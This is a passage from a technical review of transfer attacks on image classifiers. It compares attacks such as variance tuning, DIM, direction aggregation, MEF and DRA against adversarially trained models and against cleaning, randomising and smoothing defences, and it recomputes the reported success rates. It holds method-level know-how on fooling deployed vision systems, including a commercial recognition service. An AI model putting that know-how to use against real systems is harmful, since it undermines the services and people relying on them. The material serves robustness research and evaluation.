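TA-Bench also compared variance tuning with a plain baseline. VMI-FGSM computes gradients at 20 noisy copies in each iteration, so the baseline added uniform noise and averaged the same number of gradients, without the correction term. The baseline transferred better on average over the ten surrogates. The same happened with two other attacks that average over altered copies, and again when the limit was on the perturbation's Euclidean length. The study concludes that the main cause of the attacks' success may be "input augmentation and gradient averaging, instead of what were claimed".

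The algebra of variance tuning makes this result unsurprising. If VMI-FGSM mostly uses the average gradient from the previous iteration, plus one noisy gradient, then using the current iteration's average should work at least as well.

However, noise seems to work well only with averaging. When TA-Bench used a single noisy copy in each iteration of I-FGSM, the targets' average accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 89.3%, while momentum without noise lowered it to 87.6%. I-FGSM takes the sign at every step, so over 100 iterations the noisy version adds up signs from 100 noisy copies, much as direction aggregation does within one iteration. This is evidently not enough by itself. Unlike in direction aggregation, the image moves between copies, and the budget of 8 clips the total long before the end.

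Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by giving older attacks more copies. They tested the core of each attack, without its usual additions, on 5,000 images with a budget of 16. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, variance tuning with 20 copies succeeded on 68.6% of images, and the older DIM with one copy succeeded on 65.4%. With 20 copies, DIM reached 76.5%, so its resizing of the image was a better use of the gradients than variance tuning's added noise.

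They describe DIM and actually shifting the image (the idea behind TIM) as consistently the best of five such attacks, but their wider set of results varies more. The surrogate here is ResNet-50.

| Attack | DenseNet-121, % | VGG-19, % | Inception-v3, % | ViT, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing (DIM) | 99.0 | 99.1 | 69.8 | 36.9 |
| Shifting (TIM) | 96.9 | 96.1 | 63.0 | 34.5 |
| Noise (variance tuning) | 95.4 | 92.5 | 67.1 | 35.9 |
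| Scaling (SIM) | 93.8 | 85.6 | 61.8 | 29.5 |
| Mixing in other images (Admix) | 86.7 | 83.5 | 53.4 | 26.5 |

Noise beats shifting on Inception-v3 and ViT. On ViT, it trails resizing by one point, which is about one standard error with 5,000 images. The advantage of resizing is clearest on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, where all the attacks already do well.

Zhao and colleagues explain the ranking by diversity, which they measure as the average change that each alteration causes in the surrogate's score for its top prediction. Resizing changes the score by 0.23, shifting by 0.0017 and noise by about 0.0001. These values match the order of the ranking but not the size of its gaps. Resizing is more than 100 times as diverse as shifting by this measure, but its success rates are only 2 to 7 points higher. The measure may also miss much of the diversity that noise creates, because large increases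 and decreases can cancel when signed changes are averaged.

These studies and the 2026 benchmark agree that averaging helps. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DIM scored 49.6% on average, while a version that averages over several resized copies scored 68.1%. But the benchmark ranks Admix above DIM, at 56.6%, while Zhao and colleagues rank Admix last. The rankings probably differ because the original Admix averages over several copies and the original DIM uses one. A ranking of attacks at their published settings therefore partly reflects how many gradients each attack computes.

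An attack's advantage can disappear when it is added to a stronger baseline. TA-Bench tested NAA, which disrupts the features inside the surrogate. Adding NAA to I-FGSM lowered the targets' average accuracy from 91.6% to 72.7%. Adding it to a baseline that combined momentum, noise, resizing, shifting and random removal of parts of the perturbation left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 42.6% compared with 42.4% without NAA. Huang and colleagues tested direction aggregation together with DIM and TIM, so its gains are less likely to disappear in this way. Neither TA-Bench nor Zhao and colleagues tested direction aggregation, but their results suggest that DIM with 30 resized copies is the most important baseline to compare it with.

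Attacks with the same limit per pixel can differ in how visibly they change an image. Using five measures of image quality, Zhao and colleagues found that almost all the transfer attacks altered the image more noticeably than PGD did under the same limit. Comparisons should therefore report how visible the changes are along with the success rate.

### A test on a commercial service

In 2025, *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* reported that its attack did better than its baselines against Baidu Cloud's image-recognition service. The attacker doesn't know the service's architecture, training data or image processing, so success shows that adversarial examples can transfer to a deployed system, which benchmarks on public networks can't show. It is much weaker evidence of why one attack beats another, since the provider may change the model at any time and its labels need not match those of ImageNet.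 The difference in labels affects the results that Zhao and colleagues obtained on Google Cloud Vision, where PGD succeeded on 55% of images, variance tuning on 61% and DIM on 65%. All their rates for this service are whole numbers, which suggests a sample of about 100 images. The standard error of each rate would then be about 5 points, too large to separate variance tuning from DIM. An attacker also has to upload an image file, and saving the file rounds every pixel value to a whole number. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images before laboratory tests as well, so that fractional pixel values, which would never reach a real target, don't affect an attack's measured success rate.

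## Tests against adversarially trained models

The direction-aggregated attack achieved its best average success rate, 94.6% with four surrogates, against three networks trained by the method in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017). Networks that train on attacks against their own current weights are much harder to fool by transfer, and the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes one. The benchmark's success rates also count the target's mistakes on clean images, so they need correcting before they can be compared with the 2021 results.

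### Training on attacks against the current model

Standard adversarial training looks for network weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta, y)\right].$$

Training approximates the inner maximum with an attack because nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network. For each batch of images, the training program runs several steps of PGD against the current weights, computes the loss on the resulting adversarial images and adjusts the weights to lower it. Each update changes the weights, so the next batch needs a new attack. With ten attack steps, one update takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one.

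Wong, Rice and Kolter describe a variant that needs less computation, called "free" adversarial training, in *Fast is better than free* (2020). The method trains on each batch several times in a row, taking one attack step and updating the weights each time, and makes proportionally fewer passes through the dataset. Even so, a robust ImageNet classifier took two days to train.

Training on one-step attacks reduces computation much further. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception-v3 this way, and it resisted one-step attacks well. Tramèr and colleagues found that much of this resistance was illusory. One-step examples computed from this Inception-v3's own gradient produced an error rate of 26.6% on it, while examples built on an ordinary Inception-v4, without access to the defended network, produced 36.3%.

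The explanation is gradient masking, in which the gradient at an image stops being a useful guide to the loss further away. The training objective rewards the network for making the one-step attack fail, and the network can do this just as well by distorting the gradient as by becoming robust. On an ordinary Inception-v3, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found, compared with only 7% on the adversarially trained version. Moving the image by half the budget in a random direction before computing the gradient raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%.

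### Training on examples from other models

To keep a network from learning to distort its gradient, ensemble adversarial training takes some of the adversarial examples from other networks. Those networks have fixed weights, so the network in training can't weaken their attacks by changing its own gradient.

For each batch, the program randomly picks a source, either one of the fixed networks or the network being trained. It replaces half of the images with one-step adversarial examples computed on that source. The attack moves each image towards the label to which the source assigns the lowest probability. Training can use examples precomputed from the fixed networks, so it requires less computation than standard adversarial training, although Tramèr and colleagues computed theirs during training.

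The table lists the three networks that Huang and colleagues later used as targets. Error rates are in percent, for a perturbation budget of 16. The last column gives the highest error among 20 transfer attacks from networks that were not used to generate training examples.

| Network | Fixed sources of examples | Clean images | One-step white-box attack | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
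| Inception-v3 (ens3) | Inception-v3, ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception-v3 (ens4) | Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Inception-v3, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

The most damaging transfer attack raised the adversarially trained models' error by only 7 to 10 percentage points above their error on clean images. In the same kind of test, the error of an ordinary Inception-v3 rose by 29 points.

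The networks do much worse when the attacker uses their own gradients more effectively. Tramèr and colleagues say that ensemble adversarial training is not robust to white-box iterative attacks, or to one-step attacks that begin with a random step. They don't report the error rates but describe them as similar to those of the Inception-v3 trained on its own one-step examples. That network's error rate was 58.3% under a two-step attack and 64.8% under the random-start attack, compared with 22.0% on clean images. Attacks using only one or two gradients therefore caused it to misclassify about half of the images it had labelled correctly.

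These results are consistent with the method's aim, which was to resist transfer. Tramèr and colleagues also prove a bound on the error under future transfer attacks, provided those attacks are not "much stronger" on average than the ones used in training. One-step attacks transferred best at the time, so training on them was sensible. Adding a random start, which worked well with full access to the model, reduced transfer.

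Adversarial training often failed against the attacks of 2019 to 2021. All three networks had trained on one-step examples from an Inception-v3, yet Huang and colleagues' DA-TI-DIM examples, built on Inception-v3 alone, fooled them on 62.9% to 77.4% of images. Older attacks, which lacked direction aggregation, also did well with enough surrogates. DIM averaged 16.2% with Inception-v3 alone and 56.3% with four surrogates, and TI-DIM reached 79.5% with four. Adding direction aggregation improved on these rates.

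### Results on a stronger target

For the adversarially trained model in their benchmark, Wang and colleagues cite the paper by Wong, Rice and Kolter, without saying exactly which network they used. The attacks look surprisingly alike on this target:

| Attack | Success rate on the adversarially trained model, % |
|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 |
| FGSM | 40.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 |
| VMI-FGSM | 41.9 |
| MI-FGSM on four surrogates | 43.4 |
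| MEF | 47.6 |
| PGN | 49.0 |
| OPS | 60.9 |

MEF's average success rate was 54 points higher than I-FGSM's on the 12 models other than the surrogate, ResNet-50, but only 8 points higher on this adversarially trained model. Here MEF also falls slightly behind PGN and GRA (49.7%), by 14 to 21 images out of 1,000. That gap may be due to chance, but the large lead MEF has over both methods on ordinary networks has clearly disappeared.

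Adding ordinary surrogates doesn't help much either. Going from one surrogate to four raised MI-FGSM's success rate by less than 3 points, while a similar change added 40 points to DIM's average on the ensemble adversarially trained networks. The tests used different surrogates and images, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap.

### Subtracting the clean errors

Mistakes on clean images explain why an attack that barely works seems to fool the model on 40% of images. Let $c$ be the model's error rate on clean images and $s$ the attack's success rate on the images that the model labels correctly before the attack. If images that start out wrong stay wrong, the measured rate is

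$$A = c + (1 - c)\,s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{A - c}{1 - c}.$$

A case with a known clean error comes from Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They tested 17 defended ImageNet models, which had an average error of 28.34% without any attack. VNI-FGSM examples built on undefended surrogates raised this to 30.01%, and examples built on a defended surrogate raised it to 36.41%. The rates of correct labels turned into wrong ones are therefore roughly

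$$\frac{30.01 - 28.34}{100 - 28.34} \approx 2.3\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{36.41 - 28.34}{100 - 28.34} \approx 11.3\%.$$

The defended surrogate seems to make the attack about a fifth more effective before the subtraction, but the attack is almost five times as effective after it.

Wang and colleagues don't report the clean error of their adversarially trained model, but it is probably just below the success rates of the weakest attacks that accept any wrong label. The lowest of these rates is 38.4%, from a method called ADA, and several others lie between 39% and 40%. The clean error could also be slightly above 38.4%, since a perturbation occasionally corrects a mistake. This effect seems to be small. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, the largest net reduction in error on defended ImageNet models was 0.20 points.

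The following table applies the formula with a clean error of 38.4%, and again with 35% to show how much the assumption matters.

| Attack | Measured rate, % | Corrected, if clean error is 38.4% | Corrected, if clean error is 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 2 | 7 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 4 | 9 |
| VMI-FGSM | 41.9 | 6 | 11 |
| MI-FGSM on four surrogates | 43.4 | 8 | 13 |
| MEF | 47.6 | 15 | 19 |
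| PGN | 49.0 | 17 | 22 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 37 | 40 |

The assumption matters a lot for the weak attacks but little for OPS. Averaging gradients over nearby points helps either way, since PGN's corrected rate is at least twice MI-FGSM's. But even PGN fails on about four in five of the images that the model classifies correctly without an attack.

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) avoids the problem by counting only changes in the model's prediction. It used a normally trained surrogate to attack two networks, a normally trained ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. VMI-FGSM changed the prediction on 94.8% of images for the normally trained network and 12.7% for the adversarially trained one. The paper doesn't state the budget beside these rates, but it was presumably 16, because the same attack changed only 1.9% of the adversarially trained network's predictions at a budget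 of 4. The 12.7% is close to the corrected rates for VMI-FGSM above, although this measure also counts changes from one wrong label to another.

Targeted attacks have almost no clean-error floor, because a mistake on a clean image counts as a success only if it produces the label the attacker chose. In the benchmark, nearly all of these attacks succeeded on 0.0% to 0.3% of images against the adversarially trained model. L2T, for example, reached 93.6% on a vision transformer but only 0.2% here. Targeted attacks are harder in general, so these low rates don't by themselves show how large the floor is. One exception is OPS, which has a targeted rate of 45.2%. That is higher than its rates of 13.0% to 34.3% on undefended networks other than the surrogate, so I suspect an error in that row.

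### Why the 2021 results need less correction

Huang and colleagues started from images that their targets labelled correctly, with few if any exceptions, so the 94.6% needs almost no correction.

Comparing these results with uncorrected benchmark results can be misleading in either direction. I-FGSM succeeded on 2.9% to 5.8% of images against the ensemble adversarially trained networks and on 39.7% against the benchmark's model, which makes the benchmark's model look far weaker, but the rates are similar after the correction. For strong attacks, the uncorrected results make the benchmark's model look easier to fool than it is. PGN's uncorrected rate of 49.0% is about half of 94.6%, but its corrected rate is less than a quarter of 94.6%.

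Selecting photographs that seven networks all label correctly tends to favor easy ones, though, and a network's label is probably harder to change on these than on images it barely gets right. A rough check is to apply the same correction to the most successful transfer attacks in Tramèr and colleagues' results, which gives success rates of 13.6%, 12.1% and 8.5% on the three networks. FGSM, their strongest kind of transfer attack, reached 10.5%, 10.0% and 4.5% on the selected images. The lower rates are consistent with easier images, but the comparison is also between the most successful of 20 attacks and a single attack.

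Huang and colleagues did not test direction aggregation on a network trained on attacks recomputed against its current weights, and the benchmark doesn't include their attack. Its success rate on such a network is therefore unknown. PGN also averages over random points around the image, so its corrected rate of about 20% is probably a better estimate than 94.6% when the surrogate is a single ordinary network.

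### Adversarially trained surrogates

The surrogates so far were all trained normally, so their gradients may have little in common with those of an adversarially trained target. Averaging over noise can't correct that, but using an adversarially trained surrogate might.

Djilani and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because most of their attacks used the same surrogate architecture, WideResNet-101-2, with and without adversarial training. They tested 5,000 images with a perturbation budget of 4. Against robust targets, the adversarially trained surrogates raised success rates by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The success rate of GHOST, an attack that randomly varies the surrogate's internal connections, rose from 0.5% to 8.2% on Swin-L, a large and very robust transformer. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the adversarially trained surrogates lowered success rates by an average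 of 35 points, and GHOST's fell from 49.4% to 18.0%.

They also measured the cosine similarity between the surrogates' and targets' gradients on 1,000 images. The robust targets' gradients were more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even when the architectures were very different, which fits the attack results.

Fenaux and colleagues tested many more targets, running nine attacks on 68 undefended and 17 defended ImageNet models. Their budget was also 4, and they used 5,000 images. The defended surrogates were the worst, median and best of 21 models, ranked by accuracy under a strong white-box attack. The table shows how many points the attacks added to the clean error on average.

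| Surrogate | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Worst defended | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Median defended | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Best defended | 7.8 | 4.4 |

Attacks generally did better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended, with a few exceptions. Against defended ImageNet models, BIA and SSAH did slightly better with undefended surrogates, but neither ever added more than 1.5 points. LGV worked well against undefended targets even from the best defended surrogate, adding 31.9 points. It continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking, which may erase much of the adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues also name LGV as an exception, along with UAP, which builds one perturbation for all images. Neither attack gained consistently from robust surrogates against robust targets.

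The choice of surrogate mattered more than the choice of attack. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for measuring robustness, isn't designed for transfer, but it added 4.8 points to the error of defended ImageNet models when run on the median defended surrogate. None of the nine attacks added more than 3.7 points from undefended surrogates. VNI-FGSM and PGN, which are designed for transfer, added 8.1 and 7.7 points from the same defended surrogate. Gradient averaging seems useful with either kind of surrogate, although VNI-FGSM and PGN also differ from AutoAttack in other ways.

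Adversarial examples did not reliably transfer better when they came from a more robust surrogate. On CIFAR-10, Fenaux and colleagues compared ten defended surrogates and found correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 for the nine attacks. With only ten surrogates, a correlation of 0.5 could easily be due to chance, so the test can't rule out a moderate effect.

An attacker may not know whether the target is defended. Fenaux and colleagues modelled this as a game and found that revealing whether the target is defended would lower the defender's accuracy on ImageNet by at most 0.64 points for any of the attacks. The drop is small partly because an attacker who has to guess will mostly choose a defended surrogate anyway.

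### A conflicting result

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that adversarially trained surrogates produced stronger attacks on both ordinary and adversarially trained targets. They applied free adversarial training to 36 architectures, then used 2,000 images to test transfer from four small networks to eight larger ones, with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. Their attack, MIG, averages gradients over copies of the image at different brightness levels, and had a perturbation budget of 16. The table gives the targets' accuracy on the adversarial images, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

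| Surrogate | Ordinary targets, % correct | Adversarially trained targets, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

The right-hand column supports the other studies. If perturbations rarely correct mistakes, the targets kept about 3.7 times as many of their correct labels under attacks from ordinary surrogates, whatever their clean accuracy. The effect also appeared between convolutional networks and vision transformers, so it wasn't confined to similar architectures.

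Awad and colleagues also compare the two columns and conclude that adversarially trained networks are especially vulnerable to each other. This comparison depends on clean accuracy, which may be lower for the adversarially trained targets. For example, if clean accuracy were 50% for the adversarially trained networks and 80% for the ordinary ones, 26% and 33% of the initially correct predictions would remain correct, a much smaller difference than between 13.2% and 26.6%.

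The results in the left-hand column contradict the other studies, which found that defended surrogates do much worse against ordinary targets. The larger budget and the attack could both be reasons for the difference. The strength of the adversarial training may also matter, as it did in the study by Zhang and colleagues. All the adversarially trained networks here came from one training procedure, which could make them more alike than defended models from different groups. A test with several training strengths and several budgets on the same networks could separate these explanations.

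### A surrogate fitted to the data distribution

DRA (distribution-relevant attack) had the highest success rate on the benchmark's adversarially trained model, 70.8%, using a surrogate that had no adversarial training. Before the attack, it fine-tunes an ordinary network with an extra loss term that measures the difference between the gradient of the network's implied density of images in a class and the gradient of the true density. The true density's gradient gives the direction in which an image becomes more typical of its class. If the surrogate matches that gradient well, an attack that uses the surrogate's gradient should make the image less typical of its class, which would affect any model that has learned roughly the same classes.

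After correction for the clean error of 38.4%, the rate for DRA is 53%, well above the 37% for OPS. Wang and colleagues use MI-FGSM by default for attacks that modify the surrogate, and with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM has a corrected rate of only 4%. Fine-tuning the surrogate thus helped far more than PGN's averaging did. DRA also worked well on ordinary targets, with rates of 75.3% to 97.8%, so it avoided the losses that Djilani and colleagues and Fenaux and colleagues found with adversarially trained surrogates. The benchmark doesn't combine DRA with PGN or direction aggregation, so it is not clear how much averaging would add with a fine-tuned surrogate.

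### Transfer success and robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. An image doesn't count if even one transferred example fools the model, so an attack's success rate puts an upper limit on robust accuracy. On Huang and colleagues' images, DA-TI-DIM shows that the three ensemble adversarially trained networks have an average robust accuracy of at most 5.4% at a budget of 16. This is strong evidence that those networks are not robust, a weakness that white-box attacks had already exposed in 2017. The result is not evidence about networks trained differently.

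A low transfer rate doesn't show that a model is robust. In *RobustBlack*, pure transfer attacks from an ordinary surrogate changed 1.0% to 2.9% of an adversarially trained ResNet-50's predictions at a budget of 4, while AutoAttack succeeded on 43.8% of images. Transfer tests and AutoAttack can also rank defences differently. A model that combines a robust network with an ordinary one came second under AutoAttack but did worse than some much older defences against several transfer attacks. Djilani and colleagues suggest that its ordinary component shares weaknesses with ordinary surrogates.

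Swin-L had the highest robust accuracy in the comparison, 59.56% at a perturbation budget of 4. At the time, it ranked first on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard, which uses AutoAttack to compare defended models, though newer models may have since overtaken it. It still mislabelled about 40% of images, including those it got wrong without an attack, under perturbations a quarter the size of those in most of the transfer studies.

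## Tests against defences that clean, randomise or certify

Adversarial training changes a classifier's weights, while many other defences change the image before classification to remove or disrupt the perturbation. Randomized smoothing also provides a proof that small changes to an image can't alter its label. Huang and colleagues tested five defences that clean or randomise the image and concluded that current defences do not prevent transferable attacks. Their results support that conclusion for those five, but most transfer attacks still do poorly against some of the defences included in later tests.

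### Cleaning the image

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) found in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* that training a denoiser to reproduce the clean image pixel by pixel isn't enough to protect a classifier. On adversarial images built on Inception-v3 with a budget of 16, such a denoiser removed 62% of the average pixel error, but Inception-v3's accuracy was 13.8% on the cleaned images, compared with 14.4% without cleaning. The remaining noise grew as it passed through the network's layers.

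Their defence, HGD, trains the denoiser $D$ to restore the classifier's responses instead of the pixels:

$$L = \left\|f_l(D(x^*)) - f_l(x)\right\|_1,$$

where $f_l$ is the output of a layer near the top of the network. The classifier's weights stay fixed. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), which reports on a 2017 contest at the machine-learning conference NIPS, one version compares the outputs of the last convolutional layer and another compares the raw class scores. HGD won the contest's defence track.

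To train HGD, Liao and colleagues attacked each of 30,000 photographs in seven ways, all forms of FGSM or I-FGSM, with perturbation budgets between 1 and 16. HGD therefore learned to remove perturbations from attacks that use neither momentum nor gradient averaging.

Other defences clean images by compressing them. JPEG cuts an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, which discards much of the fine detail. Feature distillation (FD) adapts this rounding to suit a classifier instead of the human eye. ComDefend replaces JPEG with trained networks that compress the image and reconstruct it.

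NRP (neural representation purifier) is another learned cleaner, which derives its training signal automatically instead of relying on labels. DiffPure uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images step by step. It first adds noise to the suspect image,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^* + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is Gaussian and a smaller $\bar\alpha_t$ means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise, ideally along with the perturbation that the noise has drowned out. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much erases details that the classifier needs.

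### Randomising the image

Random resizing and padding (R&P) came second in the contest. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resize each 299 by 299 image to a random side length between 299 and 330 pixels, then place it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame of zeros. The method has 12,528 possible patterns and requires no retraining.

Random resizing and padding (R&P) worked very well against the C&W attack when the attacker did not know about the defence. The attack reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 0%, but with R&P the network labelled 96.9% of the same adversarial images correctly. C&W looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so shifting the image slightly often restores the correct label. FGSM perturbations with a budget of 10 were harder to disrupt, and R&P raised accuracy on them only from 33.0% to 52.4%.

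The contest entry placed the random layers in front of the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 that Huang and colleagues later used as a target. It scored 0.924, while adversarial training alone scored 0.773 and came 56th of 107.

Later papers call the third-placed entry NIPS-r3 and cite its released code. They usually describe it as a group of adversarially trained networks that classify randomly transformed copies of the image.

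### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\left[f(x + \xi) = c\right], \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The classifier $f$ normally trains on noisy images so that it can cope with them. If the winning label has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

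$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change it, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The reason is that moving an image by much less than $\sigma$ barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much either. With $\sigma = 0.5$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and $p = 0.9$, the certified radius $R$ is 0.64.

### The five-defence test

Huang and colleagues generated their adversarial images with the same four normally trained surrogates as before. They placed FD and ComDefend in front of the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2. The last row gives the success rates on that network without cleaning.

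| Attack success rate (%) | TI-DIM | SI-NI-TI-DIM | DA-TI-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 84.8 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| R&P | 75.3 | 91.3 | 93.6 |
| NIPS-r3 | 80.7 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| FD | 84.2 | 93.7 | 94.4 |
| ComDefend | 79.6 | 91.9 | 94.3 |
| Average of the five | 80.9 | 93.5 | 94.6 |
| Network without cleaning | 73.3 | 90.3 | 93.0 |

The paper reports DA-TI-DIM's average as 94.8%, including in its abstract, but the five entries average 94.6%. The lead over the best baseline is therefore 1.2 points instead of 1.3. Most of that lead comes from R&P and ComDefend, where DA-TI-DIM succeeded on 23 and 24 more of the 1,000 images, respectively. The two attacks tied on HGD.

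FD and ComDefend provided no protection in this test. All three attacks succeeded more often with the cleaning step than without it, and FD raised TI-DIM's success rate by 10.9 points. Compression may cause some of the extra errors on clean images too, since the photographs were chosen because the undefended networks label them correctly. Testing FD and ComDefend on the unattacked photographs would show whether this is so.

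The five defences are also not independent tests. FD and ComDefend both use the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 as their classifier, and R&P probably does too, because its contest entry did. For DA-TI-DIM, the success rates on these three defences differ by only 0.6 to 1.4 points from the rate on that classifier alone. These three results mostly confirm that the attack fools the classifier, which the experiment with four surrogates had already shown.

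### The nine-defence test

In the same year, Wang and He tested variance tuning against nine defences. These included two simple methods, ordinary JPEG compression and bit reduction, which lowers the number of brightness levels. Five of the nine processed images before passing them to ens3, one of the adversarially trained versions of Inception-v3. The strongest attack combined variance tuning with Nesterov momentum and the transformations of DIM, TIM and SI-NI-FGSM.

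| Defence | Success with one surrogate, % | Success with four surrogates, % |
|---|---|---|
| ens3 without cleaning | 78.6 | 95.5 |
| ens3 with bit reduction | 57.9 | 82.3 |
| ens3 with NRP | 58.9 | 84.0 |
| ens3 with FD | 80.5 | 92.6 |
| ens3 with JPEG | 85.0 | 97.1 |
| ens3 with ComDefend | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| HGD | 73.4 | 94.7 |
| R&P | 64.5 | 92.4 |
| NIPS-r3 | 70.6 | 93.4 |
| Randomized smoothing | 52.1 | 77.4 |

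With four surrogates, the attack averaged 90.1% over the nine defences. With Inception-v3 alone it averaged 70.0%, although the paper's text says 67.0%.

Five rows share a classifier, so comparing the other four with the first shows the effect of each cleaning method. JPEG and ComDefend again made the attack more successful. NRP lowered its success rate by about 20 percentage points with one surrogate and 11.5 with four, and bit reduction lowered it slightly more in both cases. This is a poor result for NRP, because a learned purifier should be able to beat bit reduction, which only rounds pixel values more coarsely.

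The attacks had their lowest success rate against smoothing, but some of the smoothed model's errors would occur without an attack. Every attack tested had a success rate of at least 36.9% against it, so its error rate on clean images was probably no higher than that. Even if it was 36.9%, the strongest attack changed at least 64% of the initially correct labels.

DA-TI-DIM was ahead of this attack by 1.2 to 1.4 points on the three contest entries, but the comparison is unreliable because the two papers report different results for the same baseline, SI-NI-TI-DIM. Wang and He, who ran it under another name, measured 91.3% on HGD, 85.6% on R&P and 89.0% on NIPS-r3. Those rates are 4.8 to 5.7 points below those Huang and colleagues list. Differences in images, settings or code could easily produce a lead of about one point.

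### Where the defences separate

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses a single surrogate, ResNet-50, and includes DiffPure. In its results the defences no longer look alike.

| Attack success rate (%) | HGD | NRP | DiffPure | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 5.9 | 42.3 | 8.7 | 26.2 |
| FGSM | 8.8 | 53.1 | 15.8 | 26.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 17.9 | 58.5 | 13.3 | 27.4 |
| TIM | 25.4 | 56.6 | 32.3 | 32.5 |
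| VMI-FGSM | 47.5 | 61.3 | 22.9 | 30.5 |
| PGN | 75.2 | 78.0 | 44.5 | 42.3 |
| MEF | 86.7 | 81.6 | 44.3 | 41.2 |
| OPS | 98.1 | 92.5 | 88.9 | 69.4 |
| DRA (fine-tuned surrogate) | 93.2 | 86.4 | 75.3 | 85.7 |

MEF, the strongest gradient-based attack, succeeds about twice as often against HGD and NRP as against DiffPure and smoothing. It has a large lead over PGN on ordinary networks, but that lead disappears against DiffPure and smoothing, as it does on the benchmark's adversarially trained model.

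These rates include the defences' mistakes on clean images. The benchmark doesn't report those mistakes separately, but, as with the adversarially trained model, the weakest attacks give a rough upper limit. Based on I-FGSM's rates, clean error is at most about 6% for HGD, 9% for DiffPure and 26% for smoothing. For NRP the limit is about 15%, based on an attack called DSVA. Several other weak attacks score between 26% and 27% on smoothing, which suggests that its true clean error is close to 26%.

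Correcting with these ceilings gives the lowest plausible success rates on images that the defence initially labelled correctly. MEF's rate falls to 39% against DiffPure and 20% against smoothing, OPS's to 88% and 59%, and MI-FGSM's to 5% and 2%. Averaging gradients clearly helps against both defences, but even MEF leaves most of the correct labels unchanged when the surrogate is an ordinary ResNet-50.

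Xie and colleagues found that R&P mislabelled between 0.7% and 2.7% of the clean photographs that the undefended networks classified correctly, depending on the network. Clean errors can therefore explain very little of the 92% to 94% success rates against R&P in 2021. Liao and colleagues' pixel-trained denoiser lowered Inception-v3's clean accuracy from 76.7% to 75.3%, so denoising need not reduce accuracy much either.

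Success rates for targeted attacks need almost no correction for errors on clean images, and they also differ widely between defences. L2T, which learns a combination of image transformations, produced the chosen label on 86.8% of images against HGD, 2.9% against DiffPure, 2.7% against NRP and 0.0% against smoothing. NRP is among the stronger defences on this test. It may change a perturbation enough to prevent the attacker's chosen label without restoring the correct one.

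HGD's training images partly explain its results, because HGD works against the kind of perturbation it was trained on but does little against a kind that was not in its training data. FGSM fooled the undefended Inception-v3 on 32.8% of images and HGD on only 8.8%, while MEF fooled Inception-v3 on 91.4% and HGD on 86.7%. The comparison is approximate because the benchmark may not have used Inception-v3 as the classifier behind HGD.

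NRP's results depend heavily on the surrogates. When the attacker used four surrogate networks instead of one, MI-FGSM's success rate rose from 58.5% to 93.8% on NRP, but only from 13.3% to 20.6% on DiffPure and from 27.4% to 31.4% on smoothing. One possible reason is that the classifier behind NRP is one of the four surrogates. The NRP results would then measure how well NRP protects a network whose gradients the attacker has.

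Smooth perturbations survive DiffPure better than other perturbations that fool an undefended model as often or more often. TIM is MI-FGSM with a smoothed gradient, and both have a success rate of 57.9% on the undefended VGG-16. Against DiffPure, TIM's success rate is more than twice MI-FGSM's. It is also higher than that of VMI-FGSM, which fools VGG-16 on 70.8% of images. DiffPure's noise is independent at each pixel, so averaging over a patch of 49 pixels reduces it to a seventh. A perturbation that is constant across the patch keeps its full strength when averaged, so it is much harder for the noise to mask.

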